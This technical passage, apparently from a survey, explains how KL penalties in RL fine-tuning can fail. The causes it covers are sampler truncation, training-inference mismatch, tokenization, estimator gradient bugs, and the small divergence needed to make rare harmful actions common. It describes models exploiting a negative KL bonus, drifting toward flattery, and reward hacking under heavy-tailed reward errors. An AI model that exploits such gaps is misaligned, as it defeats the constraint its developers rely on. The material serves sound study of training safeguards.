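The last term is zero when q equals π. The estimate is negative whenever q is closer to the reference model than to the policy.

Suppose the base model gives two sensible tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and spreads the remaining 0.1 over a hundred odd ones. Training changes the first two to 0.3 each and quadruples the probability of every odd token. A top-2 sampler now picks evenly between the sensible tokens and never draws an odd one. Depending on what the code compares, it could report any of four values:

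| Quantity | Value, in nats |
|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the full distributions, averaged over top-2 samples | −0.40 |
| KL divergence of the full policy from the full base model | 0.31 |
| KL divergence of the top-2 policy from the full base model | 0.11 |
| KL divergence of the top-2 policy from the base model restricted to the same two tokens | 0.006 |

When the code subtracts β times the estimate from the reward, a negative estimate becomes a bonus. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, also written for TRL, warns that exploiting this bug may be much easier for a model than doing the actual task. With β = 0.1, the example adds 0.04 points per token, or 4 points over a hundred such tokens. That would outweigh a reward between 0 and 1 and favour long replies. The bonus comes from probability on tokens that the sampler never draws, so if someone later switched truncation off, odd tokens would appear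 40% of the time. How strongly training pushes the model toward the bonus depends on the gradient of the estimate.

A minimum reply length can have the same effect. The sampler blocks the token that ends a reply until the reply is long enough. Suppose the base model gives this token a probability of 0.01, the new policy gives it 0.9, and the other tokens keep their relative proportions. While the block lasts, both models generate the same text equally often, but each token has a log-ratio of log(0.1/0.99) = −2.29. Twenty blocked positions add up to −46 nats, a bonus of 4.6 points at β = 0.1. (Hugging Face describes the opposite shift, away from the ending token, but that would make the estimate positive.)

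For PPO training, Hugging Face recommends sampling without top-k, top-p or a minimum length. Even then, a single reply can have a negative log-ratio, since only the average has to be positive or zero. A batch average that stays negative is a sign that the sampler and the KL formula use different distributions.

Developers who want truncation can also apply it during training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes saving the set of allowed tokens at each position and restricting the policy to that set when computing updates. In the example, this gives an estimate of 0.11 nats if the reference model stays unrestricted and 0.006 if the code restricts both models. The difference, −log 0.9 = 0.105, is the effect of truncation, which the same sampler would also have on the base model.

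Ignoring truncation can damage training even when there is no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning makes a reply more or less likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how far it scores above or below average. Adding a constant c to every advantage normally has no effect on average. But Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) explain in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* that if the sampler's distribution q differs from the policy π, the constant adds −c times the gradient of KL(q‖π) to the average update. This works like a hidden KL penalty with the sampler as its reference, pulling the policy towards the sampler when c is positive and pushing it away when c is negative. They prove that under truncation, a positive c lowers the policy's entropy and a negative c raises it.

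Developers can introduce such a constant by accident. Long replies fail more often, so if replies that reach the length limit count as failures, the average advantage per token becomes slightly negative. Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-weight model this way on mathematics, sampling with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. Its entropy rose sharply, and its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% to zero within 50 steps. When the training code restricted the policy to the sampler's allowed tokens, accuracy reached 69.2% after 100 steps.

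Weighting each token by π/q left 98% of the effect on entropy in place, because a truncated sampler never draws the excluded tokens and reweighting the tokens it does draw can't make up for them. The runs had no KL penalty, so they don't establish whether a penalty would have limited the damage. Wang and colleagues found that, of 55 frameworks, reports and recipes that disclose their training sampler, 7 leave a mismatch in temperature or truncation uncorrected.

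### Numerical mismatch

Even plain sampling at temperature 1 may not draw from π exactly. Large training systems usually generate replies with one program and compute gradients with another. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, so rounding makes their results differ. In 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues reported that some tokens had a probability of 1 in vLLM, the generating program, and 0 in FSDP, the training program.

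Most gaps are far smaller, but they add up. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured a gap of about 0.02 nats per token when the generating program used 8-bit numbers, and less than 0.001 when it used 16-bit numbers. Over long replies, the 8-bit gap totaled 8.9 nats. For comparison, Hugging Face suggests keeping the KL divergence from the reference model between 0 and 10. Code that takes the policy's probabilities from the generating program and the reference model's from the training program could therefore report a KL divergence of several nats before training begins.

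A second gap appears when the program that generates replies keeps using old weights. In runs where Li and colleagues never updated those weights, the gap grew by about 0.7 nats per reply with each training step.

The size of a gap does not determine how much harm it does. Li and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion weights on number puzzles for 40 steps. It solved 46.5% of test puzzles when trained with the 16-bit sampler, but only 26.4% with the 8-bit one. Subtracting the sampler's average gradient at each position, which removes the hidden pull towards or away from the sampler, brought the 8-bit result back to 46.5% even though the gap remained.

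*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap is close to rounding error in an ordinary dense network. The gap is less predictable in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks are used, and the two programs may then give the token very different probabilities. *DeepSeek-V3.2* deals with this by recording the sampler's choice of subnetworks and using the same ones in training.

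A more general correction weights each token by the ratio of its probability in the training program to its probability in the generating program. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* proposes capping these weights. Without a cap, a few tokens can dominate the update. In one mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues found that exact weights made their upper bound on the gradient's squared error more than twenty times as large as with no correction.

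*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the effect of the mismatch by using a generating program whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. In a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, the training reward under the standard program fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With the matching program, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753.

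In a smaller dense model, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while two KL estimates of how far the policy had moved since generating each batch stayed nearly flat. The training program computed both probabilities in these estimates, so its disagreement with the generating program hardly affected them. The same is true of a KL penalty towards the base model if the training program computes both of its terms. Some frameworks can log the disagreement between the two programs separately, as Swift's *training inference mismatch* page describes.

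### Tokens, texts and answers

Developers also have to choose the outcome space. A program can compute a reply's text from its tokens and the final answer from the text, so the data-processing inequality puts the divergences in order:

KL over token sequences ≥ KL over texts ≥ KL over final answers

Since one text may correspond to several token sequences, the first two are related by

KL(tokens) = KL(text) + average KL(tokens, given the text)

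where the average is over texts from the new policy. Suppose a model judges whether a procedure is "safe" or "unsafe", and that it can write "unsafe" either as one token or as "un" followed by "safe".

| Model | "unsafe", one token | "unsafe", two tokens | "safe" | KL over tokens | KL over texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| New tokenization, same verdicts | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 2.12 | 0 |
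| Same tokenization, reversed verdicts | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

A penalty over tokens is about two and a half times as large for the invisible change as for the reversed verdicts. Shifts this large are probably rare, because a given word is nearly always split the same way in training data.

An easier mistake is for software to pass replies as text, which the training program then splits into tokens again. Li and colleagues list this among the causes of mismatch and recommend passing the token IDs instead. Suppose the policy in the table's second row usually writes "unsafe" as two tokens, but the training program always reads it as one. The log-ratio is then log(0.04/0.76) = −2.94 for each "unsafe" reply. Averaged over all replies, the estimate is −2.36 nats, which is negative even though the sampler is exact.

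Harmless changes of wording can produce a large penalty over texts, just as the choice among identical doors did. If a policy opens every reply with a phrase that the base model used once in a hundred replies, the KL divergence over texts is at least 4.6 nats, compared with 1.76 nats for the earlier swap between frankness and flattery. A β low enough to allow the new opening phrase might therefore also allow the flattery.

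As with the doors, if the reward depends only on the final answer, the optimal policy does not incur this extra penalty, and its divergence over tokens equals its divergence over answers. The penalty arises when the reward is higher for certain wordings, or when training changes the wording as a side effect.

A KL penalty on final answers alone would ignore wording, but it would also leave the reasoning unconstrained. Suppose the base model checks the evidence in nine replies out of ten and guesses in the tenth, and the mix of answers is the same either way. If training reverses these proportions, the KL divergence is at least 1.76 nats over full replies but zero over answers. Anyone reading the reasoning to check the model's work would see a large change. Developers would have to protect each property of the reasoning separately, much as *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses a reward for language consistency.

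The probability of an answer is also hard to compute, because it is a sum over every line of reasoning that could precede it. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) estimates it by sampling hidden thoughts and averaging the answer's probability given each one. This estimate is correct on average, but its logarithm, which KL divergence uses, is not. If half of the thoughts make an answer 90% likely and half make it 10% likely, the answer's probability is 0.5, with a logarithm of −0.69. The logarithm from a single sampled thought averages −1.20. Sampling more thoughts reduces this error but takes more computation.

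### Noisy paths in diffusion and flow models

Diffusion and flow models start from random noise X₀ and turn it step by step into an image X₁. Many paths can lead to the same image, so its probability is hard to compute. Developers can instead penalise the KL divergence over whole paths, which is at least as large as the divergence over final images, by the data-processing inequality.

The path divergence depends on how much fresh noise the sampler adds. For a given starting noise, *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) expresses it as the average of ½∫‖u‖² dt, where u is the change that fine-tuning makes to the direction of movement, divided by the strength of the added noise, σ. If σ is ten times smaller, the same change therefore gives a penalty a hundred times as large.

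In practice, the direction of movement also has to change with σ, to compensate for the added noise and keep the base model's images the same. When this is included, their formulas give a penalty per unit of time of

‖Δv‖²·(1 + σ²/2η)² / (2σ²)

where Δv is the change to the network's output, a velocity, and the model's rule for mixing noise with data fixes η. For a given Δv, this is smallest when σ² = 2η. It is three times as large if σ² is ten times higher or lower, more than 25 times as large if σ² is a hundred times lower, and infinite if σ is zero. The same β can therefore be a weak or a strong constraint on the same network, depending on the sampler.

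Flow models and the common diffusion sampler DDIM usually run with σ = 0. The starting noise then determines the entire path, so if fine-tuning changes the path at all, the old and new path distributions no longer overlap and their KL divergence is infinite.

A sampler with some noise avoids the infinity but can still give the wrong result. Training cannot change how often each starting noise occurs, so it can only improve the images that follow from each one. With β = 1, the optimum is

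p*(X₀, X₁) = p_base(X₀, X₁)·exp(r(X₁) + V(X₀))

where V(X₀) is minus the logarithm of the average of exp(r) over the base model's images from that starting noise. The term V(X₀) is missing from the reward-tilted reference, which is the intended result.

For example, suppose a sharp image earns a reward of 1, a blurred one earns 0, and there are two equally likely starting noises. The base model produces sharp images half the time overall, and the reward-tilted version would produce them 73% of the time.

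| Base model's chance of a sharp image from each starting noise | Sharp images after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 50% |
| 90% and 10% | 60% |
| 50% and 50% | 73% |

In the first row, the reward has no effect, as with a noiseless sampler. Fine-tuning reaches the intended 73% only in the last row, where the starting noise carries no information about the image.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a process memoryless, and obtain it by setting σ² = 2η. The noise is then unlimited at the start, which erases X₀, and fades to zero by the end. They prove that only this schedule both gives the reward-tilted distribution and lets developers run the fine-tuned model with any other schedule, including σ = 0. At the optimum, the path divergence equals the divergence over final images, because the probability ratio depends only on the final image. The proof assumes a perfectly trained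 base model and continuous time, but real samplers take finitely many steps.

Later work has tried to relax the requirement. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) treats the memoryless schedule as a sufficient condition, derives a training loss for other schedules and develops a deterministic method. Under other schedules, the bias from the starting noise returns unless something else corrects it. With deterministic sampling, developers can still penalise the squared change in velocity, which stays finite, but this penalty is no longer a KL divergence over paths.

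Penalising KL(π_ref‖π) removes the need to sample paths from the new policy. Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024) use this penalty for robot controllers that generate actions with a diffusion model, in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*. Apart from a constant, the divergence is the average of −log π over the reference policy's actions. They use recorded actions in place of these, and bound the average from above by adding noise to the recorded actions and measuring how well the network removes it. The bound applies to the standard noisy sampler, so a robot that runs the same network without noise may still behave differently.

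## Estimating a KL penalty from samples

Training code can only approximate KL(π‖π_ref), even when it samples replies from exactly π. It scores each reply with an estimator and averages the scores. The code logs this average and may also use its gradient in training. The logged average can be accurate even if the gradient does nothing to keep the model near π_ref, or even pushes it away.

### Three estimators

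For a reply y sampled from π, let ℓ be the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Most training code uses one of three estimators:

- k1 = ℓ
- k2 = ½ℓ²
- k3 = ℓ + π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1

k1 is the usual estimate. It is correct on average, but it is noisy and can be negative for a single reply. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, proposed the other two as less noisy ways to measure the divergence. k2 is never negative, but its average generally differs from the KL divergence. k3 adds π_ref/π − 1 to k1. The added term averages to zero under π, so the average stays correct, and it is high when k1 is low, so much of the noise cancels.

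For example, let π and π_ref be normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0.1 and 0. KL(π‖π_ref) is then 0.005 nats. A single sample of k1 typically differs from this by 0.1, twenty times the true value, while a sample of k3 differs by about 0.007.

The next table again uses the base model that answers frankly nine times in ten and a trained model that flatters nine times in ten.

| Sampled answer | Probability under π | k1 | k2 | k3 |
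|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.41 | 1.31 |
| Frank | 0.1 | −2.20 | 2.41 | 5.80 |
| Average | | 1.76 | 2.41 | 1.76 |

k3 can hide a sampling mismatch because it is never negative. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 is unbiased only on tokens drawn from the distribution being scored. In the earlier top-2 sampling example, k1 averaged −0.40, which would alert a developer because a KL divergence can't be negative, but k3 would average 0.10, which looks normal.

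*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* reduces the noise in sampled KL estimates with a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which replaces part of the sampling with an exact average. At each position, the estimator sums over every possible next token instead of using only the sampled one.

### Reward or loss

Programmers put the estimator in either the reward or the loss. PPO traditionally subtracts β·k1 from the reward and treats it as a constant. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, adds β·k3 to the loss and differentiates it.

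For an estimator k whose average is correct, the KL divergence is the sum of π(y)·k(y) over all replies. A change in the weights changes both factors, so the product rule gives a gradient with two parts:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[k·∇log π] + E[∇k]

The gradient of E[k], the estimator's expected value, is the sum of two terms. The first, E[k·∇log π], arises because changing the weights changes how often each reply occurs, and the second, E[∇k], because it also changes the estimator's value for a given reply. Putting the estimator in the reward gives only the first term, since reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed number and makes replies more or less likely accordingly. Putting it in the loss gives only the second, since automatic differentiation treats the sampled replies as fixed.

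The average of ∇log π under π is zero, and this determines what each estimator does in the loss. The average equals the sum of ∇π over all replies, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one.

- The gradient of k1 is ∇log π, since π_ref does not depend on the weights. It averages to zero, which is why the misplaced log-ratio described earlier is no penalty at all. In the reward, k1 supplies the whole gradient, E[ℓ·∇log π].
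- The gradient of k2 is ℓ·∇log π. In the loss, k2 therefore has the correct gradient for KL(π‖π_ref), even though its value is wrong.
- The gradient of k3 is (1 − π_ref/π)·∇log π. Its average is −Σ π_ref·∇log π, which is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), with the arguments the other way round.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, derive these results and recommend k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same three gradients independently. (The literature's labels are no help here: some papers use "reverse KL" for KL(π‖π_ref) and others for KL(π_ref‖π).)

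The next table gives the average gradient with respect to the log-odds of flattery for the model that flatters nine times in ten. A positive number means the penalty reduces flattery. The correct gradient for KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.40.

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| k2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| k3 | −0.40 | 0.80 |

With k3 in the reward, the penalty makes the model flatter more. It costs 5.80β to answer frankly and only 1.31β to flatter, because frank answers have become rare compared with the base model, so training makes them rarer still. In general, this configuration penalises KL(π‖π_ref) but rewards KL(π_ref‖π). Putting k3 in both places restores the correct gradient, since 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. (The zero for k2 in the reward is a coincidence of this symmetric example, in which both answers incur the same penalty.)

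None of this is visible in the logged value. k1 and k3 both report 1.76 nats, correctly, wherever the programmer puts them.

Adjusting β automatically would not help. As Lambert recounts, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target KL divergence and used a controller to raise β whenever the measured divergence was above the target. With k1 in the loss, raising β would only add noise to the gradient without reducing the divergence, so the controller would keep raising β.

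*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) generalises k3 to ℓ + λ(π_ref/π − 1). The average of this estimator is KL(π‖π_ref) for every λ, but when it is used as a loss term, its average gradient is λ times the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π). Compared with k3, where λ = 1, setting λ = 2 doubles the pull towards the reference model, λ = 0 removes it, and λ = −1 reverses it, yet for a given model the average in the training log is the same.

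These derivations treat the whole reply as a single choice, freshly sampled from the current policy. Real training departs from both assumptions.

### Writing the sample another way

Whether k1 works in the loss depends on how the code represents a sample. Let π and π_ref be normal distributions with variance 1, where π has a trainable mean μ and π_ref has mean 0. KL(π‖π_ref) is μ²/2, and its gradient is μ, so a working penalty pulls μ towards zero. The log-ratio for a sample y is μy − μ²/2.

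If the code treats y as a fixed number, the derivative of the log-ratio with respect to μ is y − μ. The average of y is μ, so the derivative averages 0.

The code could instead draw noise ε from a standard normal distribution and compute y = μ + ε. The log-ratio is then μ²/2 + με, and its derivative with respect to μ is μ + ε, which averages μ. For μ = 2 and ε = 0.5, the sample is 2.5 and the log-ratio is 3 either way, but the derivative is 0.5 if the code treats the sample as a constant and 2.5 if it differentiates through the sample. Both versions produce the same distribution of samples and the same logged values, but the loss constrains the policy only in the second.

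The choice of estimator therefore can't be separated from the way the code samples. At μ = 2, where the correct gradient is 2, the average gradients are:

| Estimator in the loss | Sample held fixed | Sample computed as μ + ε |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 2 | 6 |
| k3 | 2 | 2 |

When samples are written as y = μ + ε, the average gradient is the gradient of the estimator's average value. This gives the correct result for k1 and k3, which average to the KL. k2 does not, and its gradient here is three times too large. k3 is correct in both columns only because KL(π‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖π) are equal for normal distributions with the same variance.

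Robot controllers trained with SAC usually compute actions as μ + σε, so a log-ratio in their loss (the k1 estimator) works as a KL penalty. A language model's tokens are discrete, and a small change in the weights cannot shift a sampled token slightly, so the code has to treat the token as fixed when it computes the gradient. If a programmer copied the k1 loss from a controller to a language model, the same formula would no longer act as a penalty.

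### The effect of a token on later tokens

Language-model code usually computes the estimator for each token and adds up the results. This gives the right value because the KL divergence over replies is the sum of the per-token KL divergences, averaged over replies. But the gradient of a token-level loss omits each token's effect on later tokens.

A base model and a new policy might each open half their replies with a direct answer and half with an anecdote. If they continue direct answers identically but their continuations of anecdotes diverge by 2 nats, the divergence over whole replies is 1 nat. The new policy could reduce this by opening with fewer anecdotes. A token-level loss doesn't encourage that change, because its gradient is zero at the opening, where the two models' probabilities are the same.

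If the reward then favours anecdotes and their share rises to 90%, the divergence over replies grows from 1 to 2.17 nats. The penalty on the opening accounts for only 0.37 nats of this increase. The rest comes from the model reaching the altered continuations more often.

The full gradient multiplies ∇log π for each token by the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ Σ_t (ℓ_t + ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_T)·∇log π(y_t) ]

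A token-level k2 loss keeps only ℓ_t inside the brackets, but putting k1 in the reward also keeps the later terms if the algorithm credits each token with the rewards that follow it.

k3 in a token-level loss is further from any divergence over replies. At each token it follows the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) for the next token, but it does so after openings that π generated, whereas KL(π_ref‖π) over replies is an average over openings from π_ref. Tang and Munos conclude that it does not give even part of the gradient of any existing divergence over whole sequences.

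### Tests of the estimators

Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on a choice among 100 options, a problem small enough for them to compute the exact gradient. They started π away from π_ref, followed each estimated gradient, and repeated every experiment 100 times. With k1 in the loss, the KL divergence rose, probably because zero-mean noise moved the policy at random. The correct gradient, ℓ·∇log π, reduced the divergence as expected, and k3 in the loss reduced it more slowly.

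When a reward was added, the correct gradient brought the policy close to the reward-tilted reference π*, and using more samples per step brought it closer. With k3 in the loss, the policy instead settled at the optimum for a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π).

The difference between k3 and the correct gradient almost disappeared when Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 7,500 mathematics problems. At β = 0.001, the two gave nearly the same curve of reward against KL(π‖π_ref). Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the direction of the divergence hardly mattered, which fits the general result that f-divergences agree for small changes. With k1 in the loss, the model moved furthest from the reference for the same reward at every β.

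The difference was large when the policy started far from its reference. Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-weight model to imitate a 70-billion-weight one by minimising KL(π‖π_ref) on the smaller model's own replies. With a token-level loss, the correct gradient reduced the divergence steadily, while k3 made little progress. The divergence fell faster when the gradient included the effect on later tokens, and faster still with noise reduction. The experiment shows how strongly each estimator pulls a distant policy towards its reference, but it had no competing reward, so it doesn't show where a penalised policy would end up.

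*A Comedy of Estimators* compares k1 and k3 in both places on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained the models on math problems with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, using fresh samples at every step.

With k1 in the loss, the added noise sometimes destabilised training. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1, while Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1. The paper gives conflicting accounts of Qwen at 0.1. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β, as expected, because this penalty can push in the wrong direction.

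k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss were both stable, and k1 in the reward led to higher scores. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain over k3 in the loss was 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not part of training. Llama showed the opposite pattern, with gains of 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on the sciences. In a shorter Qwen experiment, k3 in both the reward and the loss also beat k3 in the loss alone. That makes the gradient a more likely cause of the gap than some other property of k1.

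The researchers also trained models asynchronously, so the replies came from policies several updates old. On the number puzzle Countdown, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model was unstable without a KL penalty. Using either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised it at β = 0.005, but the other two configurations did not. None of the four gradients is exactly right for old samples, so this result is purely empirical.

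A higher score does not show that a penalty preserved more of the base model. Both stable configurations scored better as β fell, and in a separate experiment on code the best result came with no penalty. The same β also constrains the model differently in each configuration. In the only direct measurement of distance, KL(π_ref‖π) stayed lower with k3 in the loss than with k1 in the reward. But the k3 gradient targets that divergence, and according to the paper, the lower divergence does not explain the difference in scores.

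### Whether k3 in the loss is a bug

Tang and Munos call the use of k3 in the loss a bug. Its designers chose it to estimate KL(π‖π_ref), but in the loss, only the term they added to reduce noise restrains the model. Tang and Munos found such losses in published pseudocode, including GRPO's, and name the TRL and Open Instruct libraries among projects that might be affected.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat the direction of the divergence as a design choice in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. They show that k3 corresponds to an unnormalized KL divergence, which also applies to distributions that don't sum to one, and they derive a matching loss for each direction. On this view, a developer can legitimately choose KL(π_ref‖π) as a regularizer.

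The two directions have different optima. For the frank and flattering answers, with a reward of 1 for flattery and 0 for frankness, the best policies are:

| β | Flattery with KL(π‖π_ref) | Flattery with KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 31.6% |
| 0.5 | 45.1% | 58.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 91.1% |

The columns are nearly the same at high β. At β = 0.1, a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π) keeps frank answers at 9%, while they nearly disappear under the other penalty.

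A penalty on KL(π_ref‖π) is much weaker against new behaviour than one on KL(π‖π_ref). Suppose the base model gives a dangerous answer once in a million replies, that answer is rewarded, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy gives it 2.2% of the time with the KL(π‖π_ref) penalty and 90% of the time with the KL(π_ref‖π) penalty. At 90%, KL(π_ref‖π) is only 2.3 nats, since the base model's usual answers have become ten times less likely, whereas KL(π‖π_ref) is 12.1 nats. Training would first have to sample the dangerous answer to discover its reward, which may take a long time. After that, k3 in the loss would do little to stop the model from adopting the answer, even though the logged k3 would correctly average 12.1 nats.

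The gradients of individual samples show the same weakness. Liu and colleagues point out that the factor multiplying ∇log π is ℓ for k2 but 1 − π_ref/π for k3, which never exceeds 1. If training has made a reply a thousand times as likely as it was under π_ref, the factor is 6.9 for k2 and 0.999 for k3. If training has made the reply a thousand times less likely, the factor is −6.9 for k2 and −999 for k3. Replies that have become this unlikely are rarely sampled, but when one is, it can dominate the k3 update.

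Using k3 in the loss is a bug if the developer meant to penalize KL(π‖π_ref), as in code whose documentation, log and choice of β all refer to that divergence. A developer who mainly fears losing common behaviours might choose KL(π_ref‖π) on purpose. They would then need to measure KL(π_ref‖π) as well, and the token-level version only approximates it.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments do not settle which direction is better. After 400 steps of training, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model scored 59.4% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with the differentiable loss for KL(π_ref‖π) and 45.4% with the one for KL(π‖π_ref). The order reversed on the 2025 competition, where the scores were 47.0% and 52.6%. Both beat GRPO, which scored 37.5% and 33.5%, but the methods also differed in how they clipped updates. Zhang and colleagues also periodically reset the reference to the current policy, so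 their penalties did not limit the total distance from the base model.

They also identify an error that matters under either view. Training often takes several updates from one batch, so the later updates use replies from an older policy, π_old. GRPO's KL term lacks the weight π/π_old that would correct for this. If the code multiplies k3 by this weight and differentiates the product, the gradient for each sample becomes

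(π/π_old)·ℓ·∇log π

When k3 is multiplied by the importance weight π/π_old, its gradient averages to the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref). On the first update after sampling, π equals π_old, so the weight is exactly 1 and doesn't change the value of the loss. The weight still has a gradient, which supplies the term E[k·∇log π] that is missing when k3 is differentiated alone. Including the weight therefore changes which divergence training reduces.

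k2 in the loss needs a correction for older samples too, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), although its error is generally smaller than that of k1 or k3. The paper also describes a hybrid that takes its value from k3 and its gradient from k2. With fresh samples and each reply treated as one choice, both the logged number and the gradient then refer to KL(π‖π_ref).

### Penalties designed around their gradients

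Yao and colleagues argue that the form of a penalty's gradient matters more than the divergence the penalty is named after. Their method, divergence regularized policy optimization (DRPO), limits how far the model drifts from the policy μ that generated the current batch. They examine how each penalty rescales the update for one sampled token.

With KL penalties, the rescaling depends only on the ratio π/μ. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, while one that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81. A ratio-based penalty therefore responds strongly to the rare token and weakly to the common one, even though the rare token's probability changed by only about 0.1 percentage points and the common token's by 19. Using k3 instead of k1 makes the estimate less noisy, but the gradient still depends on the ratio.

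DRPO uses the change in probability instead. When an update would move a token's probability further from μ, DRPO multiplies the update by

1 − |π − μ|/δ

where δ is a threshold. The update shrinks as the change approaches δ and reverses beyond it. When an update would bring the probability back towards μ, the minus sign becomes a plus and the update grows. Since a probability can change by at most 1, the multiplier stays between 1 − 1/δ and 1 + 1/δ, however rare the token is.

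DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods in six mathematics training settings, with models of 1.5 to 35 billion weights. It also did better than KL penalties, including a version whose strength the researchers tuned in one setting. Without a limit on drift, accuracy dropped during training in three of the six settings, in one case from 25% to 17%.

The explanation for these gains is less certain. The main experiments set δ to 12.5, which by the formula above keeps the multiplier between 0.92 and 1.08, so the penalty is too weak to reverse an update. Yao and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the gain to corrections beyond the threshold, because a variant that penalizes only tokens that have crossed a separate boundary performed about as well as the full method.

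The analysis of KL penalties also considers one sampled token at a time, but a penalty can have the correct average gradient even if it pushes in the wrong direction on some tokens, as k1 in the reward does. The experiments measured accuracy and stability with μ as the reference, and did not test whether a penalty of this form would keep a model close to its base.

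## What a small KL divergence still allows

A KL penalty can allow large changes in behaviour even when its samples are exact and its gradient is correct. KL(π‖π_ref) averages the log-ratio of the new policy to the reference over the new policy's outputs, so a reply that the new policy gives once in a hundred times contributes only a hundredth of its log-ratio, however rare it was before training.

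### The cost of a rare action

Suppose the base model takes some harmful action once in a million replies. Training raises this to once in a hundred and scales every other reply down in proportion. The divergence is

0.01·log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99·log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.082 nats

Raising the probability of an action from one in a million to 1% produces a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats from the original model, the same as raising an ordinary answer from 50% to 70%. Starting from a rarer action adds little protection, since reaching 1% produces only 0.15 nats from one in a billion and 0.22 nats from one in a trillion.

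A policy can also give only one kind of reply. If the base model gives that kind with probability q, and the policy keeps the relative probabilities of the replies within it, the divergence is −log q. A limit of 10 nats, the top of the range that Hugging Face suggests, therefore allows the policy to always give a kind of reply that the base model gives as rarely as once in 22,026 replies. A limit of 20 nats allows the same for a kind that the base model gives once in 485 million.

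Averaging over prompts loosens the limit further. If a policy matches its reference on 999 prompts in a thousand and diverges by 10 nats on the other, the average KL divergence is 0.01 nats.

### The scale of the reward

The optimal policy depends on the reward r and on β only through r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If the harmful action earns Δ more than every alternative, the optimal policy multiplies that action's odds by exp(Δ/β). The table shows the result for the one-in-a-million action with β fixed at 0.1.

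| Extra reward Δ | Probability of the action under the optimal policy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 2.2% |
| 1.5 | 77% |
| 2 | 99.8% |

Rewards can grow like this during a run when the policy finds a strategy that scores much better than its earlier ones. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, ran into this problem when fine-tuning a language model. Once the model found a high-scoring strategy, the reward far outweighed the fixed penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent that, the model never started learning. They instead built a network whose KL divergence from the base model cannot exceed a set budget. This limit holds however large the reward grows, but it still allows any behavior that keeps the divergence within the budget.

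For pass/fail rewards, the right β also depends on how good the base model already is. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the β for which the optimal policy passes a chosen fraction μ of the time, when the base model passes a fraction A:

1/β = log[μ/(1 − μ)] + log[(1 − A)/A]

To reach a 90% pass rate, β must be 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. Using the same β for two base models with different pass rates therefore sets a different target pass rate for each.

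### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

A policy's gain from rare replies depends on how extreme their rewards are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the gain can be unlimited. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.) They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is a reply's true value and X is the error.

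A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). Suppose the rewards of the base model's replies are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Then for any average reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches that average while staying within the limit. For language models, the theorem also assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as in ordinary RLHF.

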